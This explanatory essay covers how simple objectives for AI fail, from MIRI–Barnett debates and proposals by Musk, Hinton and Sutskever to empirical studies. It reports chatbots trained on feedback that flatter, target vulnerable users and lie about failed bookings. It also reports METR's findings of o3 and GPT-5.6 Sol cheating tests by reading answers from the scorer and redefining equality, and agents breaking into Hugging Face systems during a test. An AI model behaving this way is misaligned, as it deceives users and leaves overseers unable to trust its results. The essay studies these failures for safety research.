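Critics often misread Barnett as saying that MIRI had expected a superintelligence to be ignorant of human values, although he warned against this reading at the top of his post. In his exchange with Bensinger, he defined his claim more narrowly. MIRI had said it would be hard to specify an explicit function that judged outcomes about as well as ordinary people do, and Barnett thought GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023, was close to being one. A machine that merely understands our values might lie about them or stay silent, but people can ask GPT-4 whether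 an outcome is good and get a reasonable answer. He expected its successors would soon be good enough for somebody to use those answers as the function.

He cited several texts as evidence that MIRI had once worried about how to specify the goal as well as how to make the machine pursue it. In one of Yudkowsky's essays, a wish-granting device throws your mother out of a burning building because you asked only for her to be farther from its centre. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI showed Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom flooding a room because Mickey had told it to fill a cauldron, and called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI.

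There were four main replies:

- Soares said he recalled people arguing all along that an AI could read Wikipedia and work out what humans value, and that the hard part was making it care.
- Some readers said that GPT-4's answers are still a proxy. Its developers trained it to give answers that people approve of, and approval can come apart from what is good.
- Others thought the two sides meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant the judgements that people make when asked, while MIRI often meant what people would value after much more knowledge and thought.
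- Bensinger conceded part of the point about timing. He said that he and Yudkowsky hadn't predicted that AI would reach GPT-4's level of language ability so early.

Barnett answered the third reply by pointing out that Yudkowsky's essay about the burning building refers to the judgements "you would make", which are ordinary human judgements. He also thought it unreasonable to demand better-than-human judgement merely to avoid a catastrophe.

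Barnett was right that something important had changed. By 2023, designers had a program that could reliably rank a contented life above a paralysed grin, which they had lacked in 2014. That counts strongly against the idea that nobody could specify even an approximate goal. But GPT-4 gave good answers on cases that people thought to ask about, while a strong optimizer would look for the outcomes that its objective function overrates, as with Hibbard's recognizer. Barnett didn't claim to have solved the problem of making a machine care, and a year later he admitted that his careless wording was partly why readers had misunderstood him. He then put his point more simply, saying that language models usually do what users mean, so stories about rigid literalism describe them poorly.

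*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that a language model learns people's values along with their arguments, so its knowledge and its values are not separate. The paper puts the probability that a language model would suggest turning flesh into paperclips at zero, even if a factory could do it.

An estimate of zero is too low, because language models learn from text that includes retellings of Bostrom's story and have certainly encountered the idea. Still, the paper is right that a system that plans by producing what a sensible person might write differs from a maximizer that consults people's intentions only when they are useful. The first kind of system acts on its understanding of what people mean, at least until further training rewards it for something else.

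*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that we can't simply assume a superintelligence would understand morality or instructions so poorly that people would have to give it crude goals. The paper reports asking a language model whether it would infect everyone alive with tumours to speed up its research, and the model said no. The answer is good evidence that the model understood the question, but much weaker evidence about what it would do, because, as the paper acknowledges, a system that wanted to disempower people would be unlikely to tell them.

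### An argument over one sentence

In November 2025, the writer John David Pressman and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued about Bostrom's reply. Pressman had written that, contrary to Bostrom, AIs would probably understand what we mean by our goals before they became superintelligent. As evidence of Bostrom's view, he quoted the passage in which Bostrom grants that the AI may understand us. Habryka objected that the passage contradicts the view Pressman attributed to Bostrom.

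Pressman replied that Bostrom's story depends on timing. Bostrom's programmers define happiness in terms of operations on a computer's memory and get it wrong. If they had already had a weaker, controllable AI with a good representation of happiness, they would have used that. Pressman inferred that Bostrom must have expected no such representation to exist until the machine was already too powerful to correct. He argued that language models had proved this expectation wrong, because they acquire rich concepts from text before anyone trains them to pursue a goal. He said that crudely training a machine to maximize a language model's verdicts would certainly give bad results, but that the task had gone from seemingly impossible to "merely tricky".

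Habryka had said he was sure that the original paragraph made no sense to 90% of readers, but he eventually said he could see the shape of an argument. Another participant objected to calling the early error a misunderstanding, because at that stage there was no mind that could misunderstand, only a program that people had written incorrectly. A third pointed out that human brains already contained good representations of happiness in 2014, and that the difficulty was getting one into the machine's goal.

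Habryka was right about the sentence. Pressman was probably right that Bostrom didn't expect usable concepts so early, since *Superintelligence* spends so much time on defining happiness in code. But the third participant's point limits what we can conclude from this, because a concept inside a language model helps only if engineers can find it and make a machine pursue it rather than something close to it.

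### Good at making people happy

In all these arguments, the machine ends up with the goal its programmers gave it, even if they worded it badly. Soares has pointed out that this may not happen. He contrasts a machine that *cares about* making people happy with one that is merely *good at* it. In training, both tell jokes, buy flowers and listen to people's troubles.

The first machine has a faulty idea of happiness, so once it is powerful, it locks each person in a heavily defended cell and pumps them full of opiates. The second has only ever had a mixture of other goals, such as getting energy and memory, and in training it happened to serve them by pleasing people.

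Suppose that developers give a machine more memory whenever its users are happier. What the machine does later would depend on what it had come to value:

| What the machine values | While the developers control its memory | Once it can build its own |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness as people understand it | Pleases users | Goes on pleasing them |
| A faulty idea of happiness | Pleases users | Drugs everybody |
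| Energy and memory | Pleases users | Builds power stations and computers |

A better definition of happiness might help with the machine in the second row but not the one in the third, whose behaviour never depended on the definition. Soares compares the third machine to primates, which evolved under pressure to pass on their genes without having any concept of doing so. The primates that invented condoms therefore weren't misapplying that concept.

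Soares thinks most of the difficulty lies in "pointing powerful cognition at anything at all", and that people shouldn't aim a machine at happiness anyway. He worries that readers who see that language models understand "happiness" will assume that better understanding also solves the problem in the third row. His list isn't complete, since a machine could want something else and please people only to avoid being shut down. One machine could also have both faults, and might then use most of the universe for memory and a small part for drugged people.

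## Do the objections reach more recent proposals?

Soares warned that a machine might not end up with the goal its makers chose. Since 2023, some of the best-known people in AI have still proposed simple goals. Elon Musk wants a machine that seeks the truth, Geoffrey Hinton wants one with maternal instincts, and Ilya Sutskever wants one that cares about sentient life. Several researchers have also worked on empowerment, a mathematical measure of how many options a person has.

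The first three sound more like character traits than scores, which matters because most of the failure stories assume a machine that maximizes something.

### A machine that finds people interesting

In April 2023 Musk said he would launch "TruthGPT", which Silicon UK's *Elon Musk Launches AI Startup xAI* describes as a maximum truth-seeking AI. When he introduced his company xAI that July, he argued that such a machine would be safe because wanting to understand the universe would make it curious. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying it would be "pro-humanity" because humanity is more interesting than its absence. He preferred this to programming a morality, since somebody would have to decide whose morality to use.

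Scott Alexander replied the same month in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that the curiosity of scientists "rarely ends well for the fruit flies" they study. He argued that a curious machine might find misery as interesting as happiness, and keep half of humanity miserable as a control group. It might learn more efficiently by scanning people and running simulations of them. Once it understood humans, it would want to study something else.

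Musk answered a similar objection in the February 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Elon Musk*. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked why a machine would prefer humans to whatever it could turn them into. Musk said that eliminating humanity would free up enough resources for only a tiny number of extra robots, all much alike, and that the machine would lose the chance to see how humanity develops.

This is a good argument against killing everyone, because the first example of something usually teaches more than the millionth. But it supports keeping only some people, since a machine could learn most of what eight billion people have to teach from a few thousand in a reserve. Musk himself makes a similar comparison with chimpanzees, which are endangered. He told Patel that humans have set up protected zones for them, and Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), a Chinese version of an interview he gave that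 October, has him comparing our future to that of chimpanzees in a nature reserve.

Programmers would also need a measure of "interesting". One candidate is the amount of information it takes to record something. A letter of ordinary English carries roughly one bit, because readers can guess most letters from the ones before, while a letter chosen at random carries about 4.7 bits. A machine that maximized this measure would replace books with random text. Alexander makes the same point about people, who are more complex than moon rocks but less complex than random noise. He suspects that something we find very boring would score highest under most formal definitions of curiosity.

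Truth has a similar problem if the machine treats it as a quantity. At the xAI launch, according to a transcript on Readwise, Musk described trying to minimize the error between what you think is true and what is actually true. A machine could reduce that error by making the world simpler. Alexander imagines a machine whose goal is to know the position of every atom in the solar system. It destroys the solar system because an empty one leaves nothing to be uncertain about.

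Musk probably didn't mean this literally. He says "maximally curious", but he also told Patel that "these things are only probabilities" and that trying to give a machine this mission is better than not trying. The stories about gibberish and empty space show that nobody should maximize curiosity or accuracy, but not that curiosity is a bad trait for a machine that has others too. Alexander agrees that understanding the universe is an admirable goal, as long as it isn't the whole plan.

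### Who marks the answers?

Alexander also objects that nobody knows how to give a machine this goal. Developers can reward it for acting curious, but many goals produce the same behaviour in training. For example, a machine might be curious only about things that already exist. It would explore jungles and distant moons as its makers hoped, but later forbid people to have children because new people would complicate what it was studying.

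*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), makes the same objection. Its main evidence is that xAI's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations after being told not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. This is good evidence that an instruction can have effects its writers didn't want. It is weaker evidence about whether truth-seeking can be trained, since xAI had only changed the text that Grok reads before each conversation.

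According to iFeng's *马斯克：AI正被“枪指着头”逼着回答问题 未来可能报复人类* (2026), Musk said in October 2026 that Grok's training records showed the grading program sometimes marking correct answers wrong. The model then tried one answer after another until something passed. Musk compared it to a person answering with a gun to their head, and worried that a superintelligence might resent such treatment. A simpler worry is that the answer key is a proxy for truth, and the training rewarded Grok for matching the key even where the key was wrong.

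Musk told Patel that "reality is the best verifier", because a badly designed rocket blows up whatever anybody believes. Patel pointed out that a machine could respect the laws of physics and still lie to people about what it had done. He also mentioned scientists who made real discoveries while working for the Soviet and Nazi governments. Musk replied that people trapped in a system don't necessarily believe in it, which may be true of many of them. Even so, a scientist can be careful about physics without caring who gets hurt.

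Musk still puts truth first, but no longer relies on it alone. Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026) reports an interview published on 1 December 2026 in which he said he wanted to give AI American values such as freedom of action and freedom of thought. He said these values "are not worldwide" but that he likes them. In 2023 he had offered curiosity as a way to avoid asking whose morality a machine should have, a question he now answers with American values.

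Alexander would start with a machine that follows orders. If Musk ordered it to be curious and it began dissecting people, he could tell it to stop, whereas a machine built to be curious would have no reason to obey. This plan works only if later orders always override earlier ones. Bostrom's genie would ignore the order to stop, because it has made the first command its final goal.

### Maternal instincts

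Musk told The Economist that humans are unlikely to be in control of AI in ten years, according to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says AI could surpass human intelligence in 5 years*. Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, also doesn't expect people to stay in charge. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he argued that trying to keep a superintelligence submissive would fail because it would easily find ways round us. The only example he could think of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother. He therefore suggested building maternal instincts into AI, so that it would care about people even when it was far more powerful than them.

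Hinton's reason for thinking that maternal instincts in an AI would last resembles Bostrom's argument that agents keep their final goals. He argues that most mothers who could switch off their love for their child wouldn't want to, because they don't want the child to come to harm. Hinton admitted that he didn't know how engineers could build such instincts into an AI.

If a programmer turned "care" into a score, the usual failures would follow, because a machine that maximized the care it gave would do best if people were always ill and helpless. But an instinct doesn't work like a score. A mother also wants to sleep, see her friends and look after her other children, and her care for one child doesn't usually lead her to seek power over everyone else. A machine with a similar mixture of motives would have little reason to keep anybody ill.

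The objections that do apply are about what the instinct responds to. A reed warbler keeps feeding a cuckoo chick in its nest even when the chick is much bigger than the warbler, partly because the chick's begging calls sound like a whole brood. The warbler evolved to respond to certain sights and sounds, which were a good proxy for its own young until cuckoos exploited them. A machine trained on human signs of need might likewise respond to something that gives off stronger signs but needs nothing. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* makes a related point about how the appetite that led our ancestors to healthy meals now leads us to Oreos.

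A baby also controls less than the comparison implies. It can make its mother come, but she decides what to do next. A machine that treated adults this way would be paternalistic. Most mothers also want their children to grow up and leave, but people might never become independent of a superintelligence. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, disagreed with Hinton at the same conference and said AI should preserve human dignity and agency.

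### Care for sentient life

Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that it may be easier to build an AI that cares about all sentient life than one that cares only about humans, because the AI will itself be sentient. People understand others partly with the same brain circuits they use to understand themselves, because this is efficient. He thinks empathy, including our empathy for animals, comes from this, and an AI might develop empathy in the same way.

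The argument depends on the AI being sentient, which nobody knows how to test. Even if the AI is sentient, human empathy for animals is a discouraging precedent. People love their dogs but slaughter more than 70 billion land animals a year for food, so the circuits Sutskever has in mind can produce real sympathy that has little effect on what people do.

Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs. If there were eight billion people and eight trillion sentient AIs, a machine that gave them all equal weight would take 100 units of wellbeing from every person to give every AI 0.2, because the people would lose 800 billion units and the AIs would gain 1,600 billion. A machine that maximized the total would also have a reason to replace people with minds that need fewer resources to run, as with hedonium.

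But Sutskever spoke of caring, and people who care about others don't usually add them up like this. He agreed that his criterion might not be the best one and suggested it for a short list of ideas that companies could consider. He also said it would help if somebody could cap the power of the most powerful systems. With a cap, a mistake about whom the machine cares for would do less damage.

### Empowerment in bits

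Truth, motherhood and sentience are hard to define in code, but empowerment comes with a definition. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as the most information that an agent's actions can carry into its future states:

*E* = max Σ p(*a*) · P(*s* | *a*) · log₂( P(*s* | *a*) / P(*s*) )

Here P(*s* | *a*) is the probability of ending up in state *s* after action *a*, and P(*s*) is the overall probability of *s*. The sum runs over all actions and states, and "max" means the highest result from any way of assigning probabilities p(*a*) to the actions. If each action has only one possible outcome, *E* is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach.

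Suppose a woman is in a room and can either stay or leave by one of its exits, each of which leads somewhere different.

| Her situation | States she can reach | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Every exit is locked | 1 | 0 bits |
| One exit, which jams half the time | 2 | 0.32 bits |
| One exit | 2 | 1 bit |
| Four exits | 5 | 2.32 bits |

The jammed door counts for less because trying it doesn't reliably change where she ends up. Death would reduce her empowerment to zero, since nothing she could do would make any difference.

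In 2017, Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed empowerment as a replacement for Asimov's laws and tested the idea in simple simulations. Their robot protects a person by preserving the person's empowerment, which covers the First Law, and protects itself by preserving its own, which covers the Third. For the Second, they measure how much a person's actions affect what the robot does. A robot that ignores its owner scores 0 bits, and one that reliably follows four different commands scores 2 bits. The robot needs no verbal definition of "harm" or "order". But a burglar could also give the four commands, and someone would still have to decide how to weigh the three measures against one another. Salge and Polani offered the scheme as a general heuristic for robots and did not claim that a superintelligence could safely maximize it.

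Jacob Cannell went further in his 2022 essay "Empowerment is (almost) All We Need", proposing that a machine maximize human empowerment, meaning people's ability to get whatever they turn out to want. People can nearly always pursue their goals better if they are alive, free and able to do many things, so a machine could help them without knowing their values. Instrumental convergence, the reason for fearing that a machine would grab resources, would then work in our favour. Cannell thinks that less would go wrong if a machine maximized empowerment than any other proxy.

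The weakness is that people use up options to get what they want. Someone with three job offers has 1.58 bits of choice, and she has none once she accepts one and can't go back. A machine that considered only this choice would try to stop her from making it. Over a longer period the job might open up more options than it closed, but having a child or spending one's savings on a last voyage might not. Cannell's "almost" leaves room for drives such as hunger, sex and raising children, which make up most of life for many people.

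A strong optimizer would also look for options that are easy to provide. If it locked the woman in and gave her a dial with a million settings, she could reach a million different states, which is 19.9 bits and far more than four exits give her. The programmers could refuse to count the settings as different states, but they would then be deciding which differences matter to people, and the formula was supposed to make that decision unnecessary.

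Looking further ahead helps with the dial, because the free woman's options multiply as she moves from place to place. It also makes the exact calculation impractical. With five possible actions at each step, there are about 95 trillion sequences of 20 steps, so a real machine would have to use an approximation, and it could exploit any errors in that approximation. Cannell also expects a machine with this goal to gain power for itself before sharing it. If its measure of our options were faulty, we might not find out until it already controlled everything.

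Recent work has moved towards narrower uses and more careful formulas. In 2025 Ellis, Myers and colleagues trained a coding assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and leave the real decisions to the programmer. Most people in a small study preferred it to a standard assistant. The same year, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner found that robots in small simulated worlds could increase one person's empowerment by reducing another's. Robots that served both people avoided much of this, but did less for the person they were supposed to assist.

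Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham, also in 2025, designed a measure of human power with such conflicts in mind. It starts from the range of goals each person could achieve, allows for people's limited rationality, and gives more weight to those with little power. Suppose a machine can leave two neighbours with 10 and 0 units of power, or with 4 each. The first option has the higher total, but a measure that penalizes inequality enough ranks the second higher. Their machine also maximizes only "softly", choosing better actions more often but not always the best one.

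Heitzig and Potham say only that such a goal might be safer than giving a machine a utility function over outcomes. Their proposal needs a good list of goals, because the locked room with the dial would still score well if the list included "set the dial to 7" and a million similar goals. Soft maximization might not help much, because the more the dial outscores an open door, the more often the machine would choose the dial.

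## What happens when current AI systems are given simple objectives?

Nobody can directly test the proposals for a truth-seeking or maternal superintelligence, because neither exists. But developers do train today's systems on simple signals, such as whether users liked an answer or whether a program passed its tests. The results are limited evidence about a superintelligence, because today's systems search far less widely and have far less power to act on what they find. Developers also train most of these systems on many signals at once, so other signals can offset a bad one.

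### A chatbot that agreed too much

Hibbard wanted to reward machines for making people happy, as judged from their faces and voices. The closest everyday counterpart is the thumbs-up button under a chatbot's answer. In April 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT to give those clicks more influence, then withdrew the update within days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. During training, the model writes several answers to a question, OpenAI scores them with a mixture of reward signals, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

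OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the old version.

OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. In an invented example of how this can happen, a man asks whether to put his savings into a friend's restaurant. The main signal scores an honest reply 8 out of 10 and a flattering one 5, while the signal from users' clicks scores the honest reply 6 and the flattering one 9.

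| Weight of users' clicks | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| 25% | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| 60% | 6.8 | 7.4 |

At 25%, the clicks do no harm in this example, and they might improve answers to other questions. Above 50%, the flattering reply wins, and training makes replies like it more common. OpenAI says each of its changes had looked beneficial on its own.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured flattery. It also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same signal that had helped cause the problem, and the tank story involves a similar mistake.

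Training GPT‑4o on user approval went wrong broadly as Hibbard's critics would have predicted, though the consequences were limited because OpenAI could restore the old version. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Hibbard had made the same change to his own plan by 2005. The change should discourage flattery that people later regret, but it would not stop a more capable system from altering people to make them easier to satisfy, which is the flaw Hibbard admitted in 2012.

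### Finding the vulnerable 2%

GPT-4o's training still included signals besides user approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already tested what happens when a chatbot is trained on approval with almost nothing to counteract it. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had trained to behave safely, and used other language models to play its users. In each round, the simulated users rated conversations, and the researchers trained the chatbot on those ratings. They chose four situations where they expected trouble.

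| Situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|
| A user wants support for something harmful, such as taking drugs | To encourage the user, sometimes with advice on how to do it |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails | To claim that the booking worked, or talk the user out of it |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks |
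| A user asks a political question | To agree strongly, however extreme the user's view |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. The training method sampled answers at random and reinforced the ones users approved of, without any clever search for ways to manipulate people.

At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for people seeking help with a drug problem, so the researchers made only 2% of the users in the first situation vulnerable. Out of 1,000 users, 20 would approve only of encouragement and 980 only of good advice.

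| What the chatbot does | Users who approve |
|---|---|
| Gives everybody good advice | 980 |
| Encourages everybody | 20 |
| Encourages the 20 and gives the rest good advice | 1,000 |

Only the third approach gets the highest possible score, and the chatbot learned it. It identified vulnerable users from what they revealed about themselves, even in a version where their descriptions didn't call them gullible. Someone reading 50 random conversations would have about a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable users. The chatbot also did no worse on standard tests for flattery and toxic language than it had before its training.

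Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to discard harmful conversations before training worked better, but in the booking situation the chatbot went from lying about bookings to talking people out of making them.

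Since all the users were simulated, the experiment can't show how many real people would reward such behaviour. The researchers concede that the smoking situation is unrealistic, because simulated users who took the harmful advice always had a good experience. But the result would hold even if only a small minority of people approved of bad advice, which is plausible. The researchers got similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has about three times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as the Llama model. They saw no sign of long-term scheming. When they rewarded the chatbot over conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the harm did not clearly increase.

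The experiment is closest to Hibbard's 2001 plan, since a person who is told that taking drugs is fine may well look and sound happy. Under his later version, the addiction would have counted against the machine if its predictions of long-term satisfaction were good enough.

### "Do what's best for humanity"

Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, has tested something closer to the one-line goals. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, asked whether a chatbot could learn to behave well from little more than the instruction to do what's best for humanity. Their method had four steps:

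1. A model writes two answers to a question, such as whether it would resist being shut down.
2. A second model reads a principle and picks the answer that fits it better.
3. The researchers train a third model on 97,706 of these choices, so that it can score any answer.
4. They train a chatbot to write answers that score highly.

In practice, the single principle was nine versions of the same idea, and the researchers picked one at random for each question. Under one version, the better answer was the one "someone who deeply loves humanity" would prefer.

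The scoring model was surprisingly good at recognizing harmful answers, and did better than a model trained on people's judgements of helpfulness and harm. The researchers also trained a chatbot on a mixture of this principle and human judgements of helpfulness. It was nearly as harmless as one trained on specific rules about harm, and it expressed much less desire for power or survival. The researchers asked both chatbots how they would protect something essential to their survival that other people might take. The chatbot trained on specific rules suggested hiding it, making alliances and building power. The other said it would not deceive or harm anyone merely to survive.

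The researchers also wrote specific principles against five traits, including desire for power and for self-preservation, and these were slightly better overall than the general principle at identifying such traits. The general principle was weakest on whether an AI should insist on having its own identity. On that question, the scoring model preferred the harmless answer only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Kundu and colleagues suggest this is because the connection between an AI's identity and the good of humanity is less obvious.

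The principle was also effective at spotting these traits only when the scoring model had 175 billion parameters, the largest size tested. In the failure stories, a simple goal becomes more dangerous as the machine becomes more capable, but here a simple principle began to work because the model was capable enough to interpret it, as Loosemore would expect. However, the scoring model only judged short written answers, and nothing in the experiment searched the world for the outcome the model would rate highest.

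A chatbot trained on the principle, without any human judgements of helpfulness, was at its best after about 250 training steps. With more training it became evasive, telling people to consult experts and offering to help with simpler matters. It ended up the safest of the three chatbots the researchers compared, on a measure that counted only harm, but the people who talked to it found it less and less helpful.

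The instruction is also less simple than it looks, because the model has to work out what is best for humanity from its training text. Kundu and colleagues call this a "potentially huge problem", since the interpretation will reflect particular cultures and may vary with the language and the era. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises the same concern and adds that it may be hard to notice which views a model favours until people are already using it. Sermanet and colleagues nevertheless call the principle "very effective" and used it as a baseline in their tests of rules for robots.

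Kundu and colleagues measured what their chatbots said about power, which may differ from what a system with power would do. They acknowledge this and say researchers still need to find out whether removing the visible signs of bad traits makes a system safer.

### Keeping a number near its target

One repair Bostrom considered was giving a machine a target with an upper limit, such as exactly one million paperclips. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models could stick to such limits. Two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, played four text games. Each model played each game ten times, for 100 steps.

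In the simplest game, the model has to keep a number close to a target. The number changes at random, falling by 1 on average at each step, and the model can add to it. The model earns 1 point for every unit it adds, but when the number is more than 10 away from the target, the model also loses 10 points for every unit of distance. Adding about 1 unit per step is enough to keep the number close. A model that started at the target and added 10 every time would be about 180 units too high after 20 steps, and would have a net loss of about 1,790 points on that step.

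Another game involves harvesting a resource that grows back, up to a maximum of 20 units. The more of it the model leaves, the faster it grows. Starting from a full stock, the two simplest strategies produce very different totals:

| Strategy | Harvest over 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Take 5 units each time | 500 |
| Take everything each time | 119 |

The other two games give the model two goals at once. In one, it has to keep two numbers near their targets, and in the other, divide limited effort between two totals, each of which brings smaller rewards as it grows.

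The models succeeded throughout some runs, but in many others they played sensibly for tens of steps and then went wrong. They raised a number far past the point where it was useful, sometimes by larger and larger amounts, or pursued one goal and neglected the other. The models received each reward and penalty separately after every step, so they had the information they needed to correct themselves.

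Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare this to the runaway optimizers of the paperclip stories. The behaviour looks similar, but the cause seems different. Bostrom's machine does extreme things because they raise its score, whereas these models' extreme behaviour lowered theirs. Pihlakas and Kuriakose point out that the highest-scoring move was always the one they wanted the models to make, and suggest that the models may have been copying their own earlier moves. A superintelligence presumably wouldn't make that mistake.

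The games are evidence against the hope that language models are safe because they don't maximize anything. They also suggest that a model may not follow a sensible, limited goal even if someone specifies it correctly. The researchers found many of the patterns by reading the logs themselves, so the study is better evidence of what kinds of failure occur than of how often they occur. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

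### Passing the test without doing the work

Much more evidence concerns systems that are good at raising their scores. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates the longest task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the estimate depended on how it handled cheating. METR (2026) reports detecting cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested using the same software. OpenAI had to approve the report before METR could publish it.

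METR normally counts a run in which the model cheats as a failure. Under that rule, GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated long-task score was 11.3 hours, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. Counting those runs as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, well beyond the range in which METR trusts its test.

The behaviour was already common a year earlier. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) focuses on o3, another OpenAI model. In one task, METR asked o3 to write a fast program, whose output would be checked against a correct answer. Instead, o3 wrote code that found the correct answer in the scoring program's memory and returned it. The code also disabled part of the timing, so the program seemed to run almost instantly. In another case, o3 changed the meaning of "equals" so that any answer matched.

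| Tasks | How often o3 cheated |
|---|---|
| A broad set of software tasks | 0.7% of runs |
| A set of AI research tasks | More than 43 times as often, or roughly 30% |
| One of those research tasks | Every run |
| A task presented as helping scientists, with real consequences | 14 of 20 runs |

METR suggests that o3 cheated more on the research tasks partly because it could read the whole scoring program for them. The true rates of cheating may be higher, because when METR tried its two detection methods on an earlier model, each missed cases that the other found.

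These results also bear on whether a capable machine would understand what people meant. Early examples of reward hacking came from programs that had no such understanding. One that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for instance, learned to circle around collecting points instead of finishing the race. But when METR asked o3 whether its plan for the fast program was what the user intended, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. Telling it not to cheat made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs.

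This is the closest thing in current systems to Bostrom's machine that understands its makers but doesn't act on that understanding. The comparison is imperfect because o3 received no reward for its scores on METR's tests. METR's explanation is that o3 learned to cheat during training, when cheating did bring rewards. It may also have treated the tests as puzzles that called for finding a trick. The scientific task was meant to rule that out, but METR concedes that a model could probably tell the task was artificial.

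*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* supports METR's explanation. Researchers used reinforcement learning to train language models in four environments that each contained a loophole, such as a proxy or a reward that the model could tamper with. The models often learned to use the loopholes without being told to.

METR warns that penalizing a model whenever developers catch it cheating may teach it to cheat in ways that are harder to detect, and recommends using each discovery to fix the scoring program instead. So far the cheating has been easy to spot, because o3 often described it openly and wrote programs that failed in obvious ways.

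METR's examples are small cases of perverse instantiation. They provide little evidence about infrastructure profusion, since o3 found a shortcut within a single task and had no reason to gather more resources afterwards. The effects can extend beyond a test, as in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

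## Can it be proved that an incomplete objective fails?

METR's tests show that current systems sometimes exploit a faulty objective, but they don't show whether every faulty objective would fail under a strong enough system. Some researchers have tried to settle that question with mathematics, mostly by making Goodhart's law precise. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. People usually quote it in Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

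Taken literally, the law is too strong. Many people aim for a daily step count and become healthier. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that some proxies never become harmful, and that stronger optimization doesn't always make results worse. A theorem therefore has to identify the conditions under which a target fails.

### A machine that only raises x

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies objectives that leave something out. In its model, people care about *L* attributes of the world, such as health, leisure and clean air, and their utility rises whenever any attribute rises. The machine's objective includes only *J* of them, where *J* < *L*. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute can mean lowering another.

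Suppose two attributes, *x* and *y*, share 100 units of a resource, and people's utility is ln(*x*) + ln(*y*). The logarithm, ln, makes an extra unit of either attribute worth less the more of it people already have. The world starts with 20 units of *x*, 60 of *y* and 20 unused, and people tell the machine only to raise *x*.

| *x* | *y* | People's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 7.09 |
| 40 | 60 | 7.78 |
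| 50 | 50 | 7.82 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.80 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 |

The machine first uses the spare units, which only helps people. Then it moves units from *y* to *x*, which also helps until each has 50. Once *x* passes 86, people are worse off than before they switched the machine on. With 0.01 units of *y* left, their utility is about 0, and it keeps falling without limit as *y* approaches zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that every incomplete objective ends this way, whichever attributes it mentions, if two conditions hold:

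- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. More exactly, for every number *u*, the possible states with a utility of at least *u* form a closed and bounded set.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to do serious damage.

The first condition typically holds because of diminishing returns, as in the example. If utility were *x* + *y*, moving a unit from *y* to *x* would not change it, and the machine would only raise utility by using the spare units. The second condition fails if something protects *y*. If a law reserved 20 units for *y*, the machine would stop at (80, 20), where utility is 7.38, still higher than at the start.

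The model also assumes that giving up some *y* always lets the machine get more *x*. But many things people value increase together. A machine that cleaned a river might bring back the fish, even if nobody had mentioned fish. This protection lasts only while the machine can't increase one without the other, and a powerful machine might find that it can make the water clearer by adding chlorine, killing the fish.

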